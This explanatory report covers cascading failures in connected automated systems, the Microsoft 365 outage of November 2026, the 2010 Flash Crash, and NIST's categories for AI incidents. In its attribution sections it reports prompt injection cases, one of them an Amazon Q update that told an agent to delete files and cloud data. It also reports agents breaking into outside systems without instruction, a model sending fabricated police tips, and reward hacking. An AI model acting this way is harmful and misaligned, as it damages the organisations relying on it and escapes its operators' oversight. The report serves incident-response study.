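# Cascading failures in connected automated systems, and telling attack, accident and model failure apart during a crisis

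## What are cascades, attacks, accidents and model failures?

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part of a system causes other parts to fail, which causes further failures. Power grids, payment networks, hospitals and cloud computing services depend on one another, and software now makes many of the decisions inside them without waiting for a person. A small fault can therefore grow into a large outage before anyone finds it. In the first hours, responders may not know whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a malfunctioning AI model. Reliability engineers, security specialists and AI researchers each study part of this problem and use their own vocabulary, so the terms need careful definition.

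### How failures spread

Coupling is the degree to which one system's state immediately affects another's. Two train lines with a timed connection are tightly coupled if the second train waits for the first, because a ten-minute delay on one line becomes a ten-minute delay on the other. If the second train leaves on time, the delay stays on the first line, though some passengers miss their connection.

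Coupling lets a failure cascade. When a city closes one bridge, drivers move to the next, which was already nearly full, and when that one jams they move to a third. Definitions differ on how far a failure must spread to count as a cascade. *Cascading Failure*, an entry in CIPedia, a glossary of infrastructure protection, gives a definition from two European research projects that requires the failure to cross from one infrastructure into another. It also gives a Canadian definition for power grids that requires only an "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements". The Canadian definition suits automated systems better, because a cloud service can collapse part by part while every other infrastructure keeps working.

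A common cause is one fault or event that makes several systems fail without any of them bringing down the others. For example, a power cut in an apartment block stops the lift, the refrigerators and the internet routers at the same moment. *Common Cause Failures*, a help page from the engineering-software company PTC, lists extreme temperature, pressure and vibration among the frequent causes. In computing, the shared element is more likely to be a supplier, a network or a faulty update. An outsider can easily mistake a common cause for a cascade, because both make several services fail within a short time. Cutting the links between systems can halt a cascade but does nothing about a common cause.

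Large disasters often combine cascading failures with failures that share a common cause. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* traces how the effects of Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021, cascaded from natural gas production to gas-fired power stations, and from there to the wider grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. But the cold also froze equipment in several of those systems directly, so part of the damage had a common cause.

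A latent fault, such as a dead battery in a smoke alarm, is a defect that does no harm until particular conditions occur. A metastable failure sustains itself after its trigger has gone. For example, when a rush of calls jams a ticket office's phone line, callers hang up and redial, which can keep the line jammed long after the rush has passed.

### Attack, accident and model failure

An attack is harm that a person, group or state causes deliberately. An accident is unintended harm from human error or from faults in equipment, software or configuration. A model failure is harm from AI model behaviour that nobody intended. That behaviour may be an error, such as inventing a dosage in a medical summary, or the pursuit of a goal the model's developer did not want.

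Strictly speaking, a model failure is a kind of accident. This report names it separately mostly because of AI agents and multi-agent systems. AI agents are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or act in the same environment. Unlike a burst pipe, an agent can look for a way around a barrier, so the traces it leaves may resemble an attacker's.

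The categories overlap in practice. An attacker can exploit a weakness in a model, most commonly through prompt injection, the placing of hostile instructions in text that the model will read. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) explains that language models do not separate instructions from other data, so a command buried in a web page can work like a request from the user. In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, added a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later.

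A model can also break into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour during training or evaluation that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these cases reached an outside party. The victim of a break-in would find it hard to tell whether a criminal or an agent acting without instructions was responsible.

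Human error and model error also combine. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to catch cheats in an English exam for immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Staff had to confirm each result, and despite that implausible figure they declared more than half of the tests invalid. The government then cancelled visas.

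Before considering the evidence from an incident, it would help to know the base rate of each kind of cause, which is how often it occurs among similar incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) states that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. This figure is a weak guide to a crisis in 2026 because it predates capable agents, depends on what the media chose to report, and would count an attack mistaken for a malfunction as a non-attack.

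### The four questions inside attribution

Attribution means establishing what caused an incident, where it came from, whether it was intended and who is responsible. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, even though a headline such as "cyberattack shuts hospital" seems to settle all four at once. Suppose a hospital's booking system fails one morning because an AI agent has deleted its database.

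Investigators first need to establish the mechanism, meaning what failed and how. The system's logs may show within hours that the delete command came from the agent's account.

After some days, investigators trace the origin to a supplier's web page that the agent had read, which contained a hidden instruction to delete all records. They may search the record of the agent's run for the decisive error, a step that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. Here it might be the step where the agent treated the hidden text as an order.

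Another question is whether anyone intended the harm. Whoever wrote that text could have been a saboteur who wanted to hurt the hospital or a researcher whose demonstration ended up on a public page. Investigators may need months to find out, and they may never do so. Only the intent of people, groups and states counts here. If none of them wanted the result, it was not intentional, even if an agent pursued a goal with great persistence.

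Courts may also need years to divide the blame. The candidates are whoever wrote the text, the supplier that hosted the page, the hospital that gave an agent permission to delete records, and the developer whose model followed the text's instructions.

The answers may come in a different order. A ransom note can reveal intent before anyone knows how the intruders got in. In Texas, the chain of failures is well described, but no single system operator was responsible for it. Sometimes nobody knows that an incident has happened. According to TechRadar, 72 days passed before anyone noticed that an Anthropic model had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened.

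Intent is also the question least suited to a yes-or-no answer. Hoffmann treats it as a spectrum, with true surprises at one end, deliberate harm at the other, and negligence and reckless disregard in between. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's internal decisions to place a case on this spectrum, so Hoffmann assumes that borderline harm was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. That default is sensible for sorting old cases, but a responder who adopted it in the first hour of a crisis might leave an intruder inside the network.

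### How NIST divides AI incidents

In July 2025, the security organisation OWASP found that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The firm itself divides incidents into three types: AI is attacked, AI or data is misused, or AI breaks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance on cyber incidents is widely used by response teams, proposed two categories instead. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented them in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026.

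In the first category, "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. The working definition comes from the playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between companies and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, any other system that it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. Roughly, these three properties mean that outsiders cannot read the data, that nobody can tamper with it, and that the system works when people need it. Raunak and Cihon's examples include prompt injection, theft of a model and poisoning of its training data.

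Their second category, "misuse or malfunction", covers incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Misuse includes a state directing hacking operations through accounts with an AI provider. Malfunction includes hallucinations, in which a model presents false statements as fact, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its measure of success without doing the task as intended.

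The NIST scheme therefore sorts incidents by the role of the AI, not by whether the harm was deliberate. It puts a state's hacking campaign, which would ordinarily be called an attack, in the same category as hallucination because the AI does the harm in both cases. Even the AI's role can be hard to classify. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the same workshop that AI can also act as a deceiver, for instance by strengthening an attacker's phishing messages, and that this role falls outside the JCDC definition.

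NIST planned one workstream for each category. The first would update existing practices for responding to cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI. The second would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, and its scope would depend on the harm, particularly to national security and public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, kept the same division. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency now plans to update its main incident-response guide, and is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible Part B" for misuse and malfunction. Neither part has a deadline, and Part B, which would cover model failure, sounds less certain.

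### An agent that obeys a hostile instruction

The hospital's agent is hard to classify under this scheme. Prompt injection is on NIST's list of attacks, and the database is gone, so the incident belongs in the first category. But the agent's own behaviour did the damage, and a sound agent would have ignored the hidden text, so it looks like a malfunction too. Raunak and Cihon's short description of the second category excludes harm that comes from a compromise of security properties. That may not settle the matter, because the attacker didn't break into anything. The agent read a page it was allowed to read and used a power the hospital had given it. Their longer working definition of the second category also lacks this exclusion, so under that definition the case fits both categories.

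Five months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, made a stricter distinction for a narrower purpose. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. Actions that result from prompt injection therefore count as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The table applies both schemes to five cases.

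| Case | Ordinary description | NIST category, May 2026 | Control incident, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's model | Attack | AI under attack | No |
| A state runs a hacking campaign through a commercial model | Attack | Misuse | No |
| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company | Model failure | Malfunction | Yes |
| An agent deletes a database after reading a hostile instruction | Attack through a weak model | Both | No |
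| A storm cuts power to a data centre that runs a model | Accident | Neither | No |

The October definition distinguishes agents that exceed their limits unprompted from agents that follow a planted order. The distinction is useful to a developer because the two cases show different weaknesses. The executive writing in TechRadar calls this treatment of prompt injection a blind spot, an objection that has more force for the hospital. On the first morning, the hospital sees only that an agent deleted its records, and it cannot apply the definition without knowing whether a hostile instruction existed.

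That evidence may be missing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May workshop that conventional monitoring may not capture prompt injection. It also reports that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. Participants also discussed table-top exercises, in which officials work through an invented crisis in their own or assigned roles, and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

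### What depends on the answer

The remedy depends on the cause. Hoffmann points out that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but don't help when a sound system is used in the wrong setting, and that better testing can reduce AI failures. If the hospital decides that its agent malfunctioned and only replaces the model, the new model can still read the hidden text.

Legal duties also differ. Under the October guidance, as National Law Review describes it, companies should first meet their legal reporting obligations, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily share details of a control incident with NIST and the NSA. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may call for both kinds of report.

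The stakes are higher between governments, because a state that blames a foreign government for an outage may impose sanctions or retaliate. If a company's agent caused the outage, the dispute is with the company and perhaps its regulators. A misconfigured server gives no grounds for retaliation. Responders don't need to know the cause before taking a no-regret action, which is a response worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. One example is saving the logs before anyone overwrites them.

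## How can one small fault bring down a large system?

Most faults stay small. When a server crashes, others take over its work and users notice nothing. But this adds load to the remaining servers, and if they were already nearly full, another one fails and passes on even more. Fairly simple mathematical models describe how this process grows or dies out. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, one of several large outages in the United States that week, followed the pattern closely, but with complications that the models leave out.

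### Load that moves to the surviving parts

In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + a) times its normal load, where a is the spare margin. With a = 0.2, a node that normally carries 200 routes can carry 240.

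The model then removes one node. Traffic moves to the new shortest routes, which raises the load on some of the other nodes. Any node whose load exceeds its capacity fails, the routes change again, and the calculation repeats until every remaining node is within its limit. If the node with room for 240 routes is carrying 200 and picks up 50 more, it fails, and all 250 must go through other nodes.

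Motter and Lai found that the damage depends heavily on how evenly the network spreads its load. When a few hubs carry most of the traffic, losing the busiest one can break up much of the network, while losing a random node usually does little. Large cascades are unlikely when all nodes carry similar loads.

Real power grids don't fit this picture well. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so the loss of one line can overload another far away. Paul Hines and colleagues, in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared measures based only on the network's shape with blackout sizes from a model of power flow. The two correlated only mildly in individual simulations, and they gave different results for which kind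 of attack would do the most damage.

In a cloud service, almost any server can do any other's work, so load spreads across the whole fleet. Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 100 identical servers runs at 75% of its capacity. If load rises by a tenth, to 82.5% of the full fleet's capacity, while 14 servers are offline, the other 86 run at about 96%. They can still carry the load if three more fail, but a fourth failure overloads every server that remains. This table shows how busy each working server is with and without the extra load and the offline servers.

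| | All 100 servers working | 86 servers working |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 75% | 87% |
| Load up by a tenth | 82.5% | 96% |

Now suppose (this is also invented) that every server has a latent fault that freezes it above 90% of its capacity. If the fleet lost 14 servers one week and took on extra load the next, nobody would discover the fault. If both happen on the same day, servers start to freeze. Once 20 of the remaining 86 have frozen, the load on the other 66 is 125% of their capacity, which they could not handle even without the fault.

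### How far a failure spreads

The branching model counts failures and ignores the shape of the network. Suppose each failure causes r others on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of r failures in the next round and r² in the round after that. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + r + r² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − r). That total is 10 failures when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the expected number grows with every round until the system runs out of parts that can fail, although a particular cascade may still die out by chance.

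A small rise in r can therefore turn a system that loses ten parts per fault on average into one that loses a hundred, and operators may not anticipate the change. If the number of follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, about 37% of initial faults cause no further failure even at r = 0.99. A few very large cascades make up much of the average, so a long history of minor incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the component behind the November outage had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

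The model's main weakness is that it treats r as constant. In a fleet that shares its load, each failure leaves the remaining servers with less spare capacity, so r rises as the cascade proceeds. Identical servers with an identical defect also tend to fail together. An engineer who estimated r for such a fleet on quiet days would get a figure near zero, which would not predict what happens at peak load.

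### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), studied two networks in which every node depends on one partner node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

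Suppose a random failure removes some nodes from the first network. Their partners in the second network fail too, which splits that network into fragments. Every node outside the largest fragment stops working, and this disables more nodes in the first network. Failures continue back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction of nodes that still work at the end. For a single network with random links, S = p(1 − e^(−kS)). For the interdependent pair, S = p(1 − e^(−kS))², because a node needs a connection to the main cluster in both networks. The single network keeps a main cluster if p is above 1/k, but the pair needs p to be above about 2.46/k.

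With four links per node, the single network collapses only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. The single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial damage increases. In the pair, about 31% of the nodes still work when the initial damage is just short of the threshold, but slightly more damage leaves essentially none working. An operator watching the pair degrade would get little warning of the final collapse.

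Two of the model's assumptions make it overstate the danger for most real systems. First, it gives every node exactly one partner and no backup. In practice, telephone exchanges have batteries and hospitals have generators, so a failure in one network often takes hours to disable another. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed later in 2010 that when enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse is gradual rather than sudden. Second, the model counts every fragment outside the main cluster as dead, although part of a grid can sometimes run alone. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the model with the Italian blackout of September 2003, but European grid operators investigated the blackout and traced it mainly to overloaded lines from Switzerland that failed one after another. Load redistribution explains that sequence better than dependence between networks does.

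### Failures that outlast their trigger

In all of these models, demand stays the same while the system fails. Computer systems often behave worse because their clients resend failed requests, which increases demand.

A hypothetical service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault delays the answers, and each client whose request times out tries three more times, so the service may now receive up to 320 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the service can again answer 100, but most of the 320 still time out and lead to more retries. The service also uses some of its capacity to answer clients that have already given up. An overload that sustains itself like this after the original fault has ended is called a metastable failure. To end it, operators usually have to turn most traffic away and let it back in slowly.

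Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this type of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They argued that engineers tend to blame the trigger, when the loop that sustains the failure matters more. Many triggers can start the same loop, so removing one leaves the system open to the others.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Connections to Microsoft 365 pass through gateway servers before they reach services such as Exchange Online (email) or Teams (chat and meetings). Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design, and most services can switch between them. Exchange Online cannot, "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reproduces.

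In July 2026 Microsoft began rolling out a fix written specifically for these gateway servers. The fix contained a latent fault that caused lock contention under heavy load, in which many tasks queue for a resource only one can use at a time. The queue formed inside the Windows process that accepts connections and used up processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. The fault was worst on newer machines with many processor cores. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

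At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. A safeguard automatically moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, where nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which draws on the preliminary report, a few servers failed in some regions over the next hours, but the general failure came only when North American demand reached its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes the missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak demand as normal operating conditions, even in combination. They would not have caused a disruption without the July defect.

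Microsoft's traffic management then steered users away from servers that had stopped responding, as it does every day. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna's statement that such rerouting "is normally what makes the service resilient". This time, the rerouting pushed the remaining servers into the same lock contention. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. All the servers shared the defect, but the moving load brought them down in sequence, so the outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade.

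CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* uses traffic data from the monitoring company Kentik to show how quickly the outage spread. Traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their normal traffic, and within an hour total Exchange traffic had dropped by 84%. Engineers could not have diagnosed the fault and intervened in that time.

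The gateway consists of thousands of capacity units, and the boundaries between units and between regions should have limited the damage. The preliminary report attributed the failure of these boundaries to "a separate issue" and didn't describe it. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the final report adds that traffic moved to other regions once North American capacity ran out. If so, the boundaries failed to stop redirected traffic, which could carry the fault from one region to another.

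The times below are in UTC. They come from Microsoft's reports, as relayed by Information Age, El Cronista (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), except for those of the two traffic observations, which come from Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
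| 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert; official start of the outage |
| 17:35 | Exchange traffic begins to fall |
| 19:20 | Engineers find that servers are missing and that demand has not surged |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass components have not worked |
| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers identify competing processes inside the servers |
| 07:20 | Engineers begin to reverse the July change |
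| 11:20 | Exchange traffic recovers |
| 16:10 | Official end of the outage |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The engineers took three hours to rule out a surge in demand, which is understandable because each working server was receiving far more load than usual. Kentik saw devices open up to 68% more connections than expected as they kept retrying. Only a count of the missing servers showed that the cause lay inside the gateway. Partway through, Microsoft acknowledged that its actions had "not provided the anticipated relief", in a status post reproduced in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). An internal memo later called the response a "fog of war". IBTimes UK reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, with diagnostic data scattered among several tracking systems.

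The repair was slow even after engineers knew the cause. Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change work on recent changes, and this one was months old, so engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier code. According to El Cronista, they then had to remove each server from service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. The company's automated recovery had not been designed for a failure this broad. Engineers repaired large blocks of servers at once, in some cases more than half a region, and switched off some of the automatic redirection. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to the other gateway.

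CircleID calls the outage a metastable failure, and the label fits at least partly. Servers that came back online froze again under the waiting traffic, and the outage continued for many hours after the North American peak. But the July defect stayed on the servers until the next morning, so the defect, the retries or both could have caused the overnight failures. Traffic recovered about four hours after engineers began removing the defect, which suggests that the retries prolonged the outage but could not have sustained it for so long on their own.

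Microsoft's account also changed over eight days. An early post on X, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), ruled out "cyber or AI" and blamed a problem during a network capacity upgrade. The preliminary report of 15 November instead blamed the July fix and attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report of 20 November attributed the 14% to planned maintenance and applied the 80% figure only to North American servers. Both reports described the same mechanism, but Microsoft needed more than a week to settle some basic facts, even with full access to its own servers.

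Outside Microsoft, the damage spread to organisations that had no substitute for email. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and Unity Health Toronto declared an infrastructure emergency. The wider internet worked normally. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe counts 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services. Reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their usual level, probably because people blamed their own provider when their messages to Outlook users bounced. Anyone who mapped the outage from these complaints alone would have wrongly included Gmail, which was working.

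### Measures that contain a cascade

Spare capacity is the parameter *a* in Motter and Lai's model. If the invented fleet normally ran at 65% of its capacity, the same extra load and missing servers would bring it to 83%, and the fault would stay hidden. But the extra machines cost money every day, and they help only if engineers know how much load a server can take. Microsoft believed it had enough headroom because it did not know that the July fix had lowered the limit. Buying more of the newest machines would have added servers of the most vulnerable type.

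Load shedding means refusing some requests to answer the rest. The 86 working servers in the invented fleet stay below the 90% danger level if total load stays under 77.4. The load is 82.5, so refusing about 6% of requests would let the servers answer the other 94%. Grid operators do something similar when they cut power to some districts to protect the others. In a follow-up to the 2002 model, Motter (2004) showed that deliberately removing some lightly loaded nodes straight after the first failure can greatly reduce the cascade, because those nodes generate traffic but carry little of it for others. Acting fast enough is hard, since on Kentik's figures a person would have had only minutes to decide.

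Shedding also backfires if refused clients retry immediately, so it needs to be combined with delayed retries. A well-designed client waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, with some random variation so that millions of devices do not return at the same moment. Limiting the number of retries also works. If clients in the earlier example could retry only a tenth of their requests, the service would receive 88 a second instead of 320 and would recover by itself. But the operator of a service rarely controls all the software that connects to it.

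Most of the email was saved because mail systems hold messages they cannot deliver and try again later, and Microsoft extended the period for these attempts from 24 to 48 hours. According to the company, no business messages were permanently lost, though some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

Partitions divide a system into cells that cannot pass load to one another. This limits how far a failure can spread but makes small failures more frequent. Suppose the invented fleet consists of ten separate cells of ten servers, each running at 75% of capacity. If a cell loses three servers, its load rises to 107% of its remaining capacity and it fails. If all the servers shared their load, the same loss would raise the fleet's load to only 77% of capacity. For a service on which hospitals depend, frequent small failures are probably better than rare large ones, because staff can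 plan for them. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft will make its failure zones smaller, partition gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. According to 365Fanatic, some of the repairs run into 2027 and others have no date.

The November outage spread through safeguards. One moved Teams onto the gateway of Exchange Online, and another moved users from frozen servers to healthy ones. Both work only if the destination has room, which it usually does when a few servers fail but not when most of them do. A safer design checks for room first, or stops redirecting when too many servers look unhealthy at once. Envoy, a widely used open-source program for routing traffic, stops redirecting by default when fewer than half of its servers look healthy, and spreads traffic over all of them regardless of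 their status. Some requests then fail, but the healthy servers do not receive the entire load.

Staged releases send a change to a few machines first and to the rest over days or weeks, which catches faults that appear quickly under ordinary conditions. The July fix passed a staged release because the conditions that expose the defect did not occur while anyone was watching for it. The release system can also fail. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes how, in September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's staged-release system sent an update meant for internal testing straight to the live service that signs users in. The automatic rollback then failed because the same system's records were corrupt.

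Staging also slows repairs. IBTimes UK reports that, in a separate incident, an urgent Microsoft fix took five to six days to reach the whole world, and that the company now wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe global deployment within an hour. Deploying that fast can spread a bad change everywhere before anyone notices. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, a faulty configuration file reached machines across the company's network within minutes. An hour is also far too short to expose a defect like the one from July, which stayed hidden for more than three months.

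## What happens when automated decisions react to one another?

The Microsoft outage required a defect, but automated systems can also cause harm when each one works as its designer intended, because each uses the others' actions as input. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen described two booksellers whose programs set prices based on each other's. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it owned no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so a book that started at $100 would pass $1 million after 39 rounds. The actual price reached nearly $24 million before anyone intervened.

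This is feedback, in which each rule's output becomes the other's input. The sellers updated their prices about once a day, so a person had weeks to notice. If their programs had updated a thousand times a second, the price would have reached $1 million in 39 milliseconds.

Systems can also do harm together without reacting to each other, if they respond the same way to the same signal. Suppose each of 1,000 trading programs has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and there are almost never 200 sellers on the same day. If the correlation between any two programs is 0.2, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is about 134, so days with several hundred sellers become common. For N programs with selling probability p and correlation ρ, the variance of the share that sells is p(1 − p)[1/N + ρ(1 −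 1/N)]. Adding programs shrinks only the first term in the bracket.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, listed on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and the main indices were already down more than 4%.

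At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report on the crash, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). Tying sales to volume normally stops a large order from swamping the market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, much of the volume came from programs trading with one another.

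High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first but soon resold them, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. A program that sells 9% of volume would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times what the high-frequency traders had absorbed. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

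| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:40 | Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, cancels large sell orders that he never meant to fill |
| 2:41–2:44 | E-mini futures fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass 27,000 contracts around |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their morning level; CME pauses trading for five seconds |
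| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at $0.01 |
| 3:08 | Futures are back near their price before the plunge |

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

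### How the explanation changed

On the day, there was a rumour that a trader's typing error was the cause. In preliminary findings published on 18 May, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not rule them out. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) criticised the findings for offering six working hypotheses but little explanation, despite running to 151 pages and drawing on data on 19 billion traded shares.

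The final CFTC and SEC report, of 30 September 2010, began its account with the fund's sell order and described how other automated traders spread its effects. The fund completed the order in about 20 minutes in May. Within the previous 12 months, it had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using several methods that took account of price and time. The report did not accuse anyone of manipulation, and CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

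In April 2015 British police arrested Sarao at the request of the United States. Fortune (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash. According to the complaint summarised in CFTC (2015), Sarao had adapted a commercial trading program to place four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market. The program moved the orders as the price moved, so that other traders could see them but almost never trade with them. This practice, called spoofing, works because other programs use the list of waiting orders to gauge supply and demand.

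Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) sets out what he admitted about 6 May. His program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, but only 81 contracts traded. Before he cancelled them, the orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. He accepted that the imbalance they created contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

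Researchers still dispute how much each factor mattered. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Their simulation produced a crash from a large sell order and fragile market conditions, without spoofing. The court documents also count against Sarao having played a decisive role. He cancelled the orders about five minutes before the market's low point, and he used the same program on more than 400 trading days, none of which is remembered for a comparable crash. But false orders can still do damage after they are cancelled if they have already driven buyers away.

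High-frequency traders seem less to blame for the plunge than they did in 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it, and found that these firms traded during the plunge much as they had on the three previous days. The firms and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The regulators relied partly on an early version of this study, so its evidence is not independent of the official account.

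Even the fund's role is disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would have put less pressure on the price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen checked the fund's trades and found that half of its orders waited in this way, while the other half sold immediately at whatever price was available. They put more weight on a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally keeps futures and share prices in line. David Easley and his colleagues found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash.

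The best-supported trigger is the fund's order, placed in a thin market with nervous traders. Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he intended to deceive and made the market more fragile, but not that the crash depended on him. In this report's terms, the Flash Crash was probably an accident that happened while an attack was also under way, and investigators took five years to name the attacker publicly.

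### What circuit breakers do

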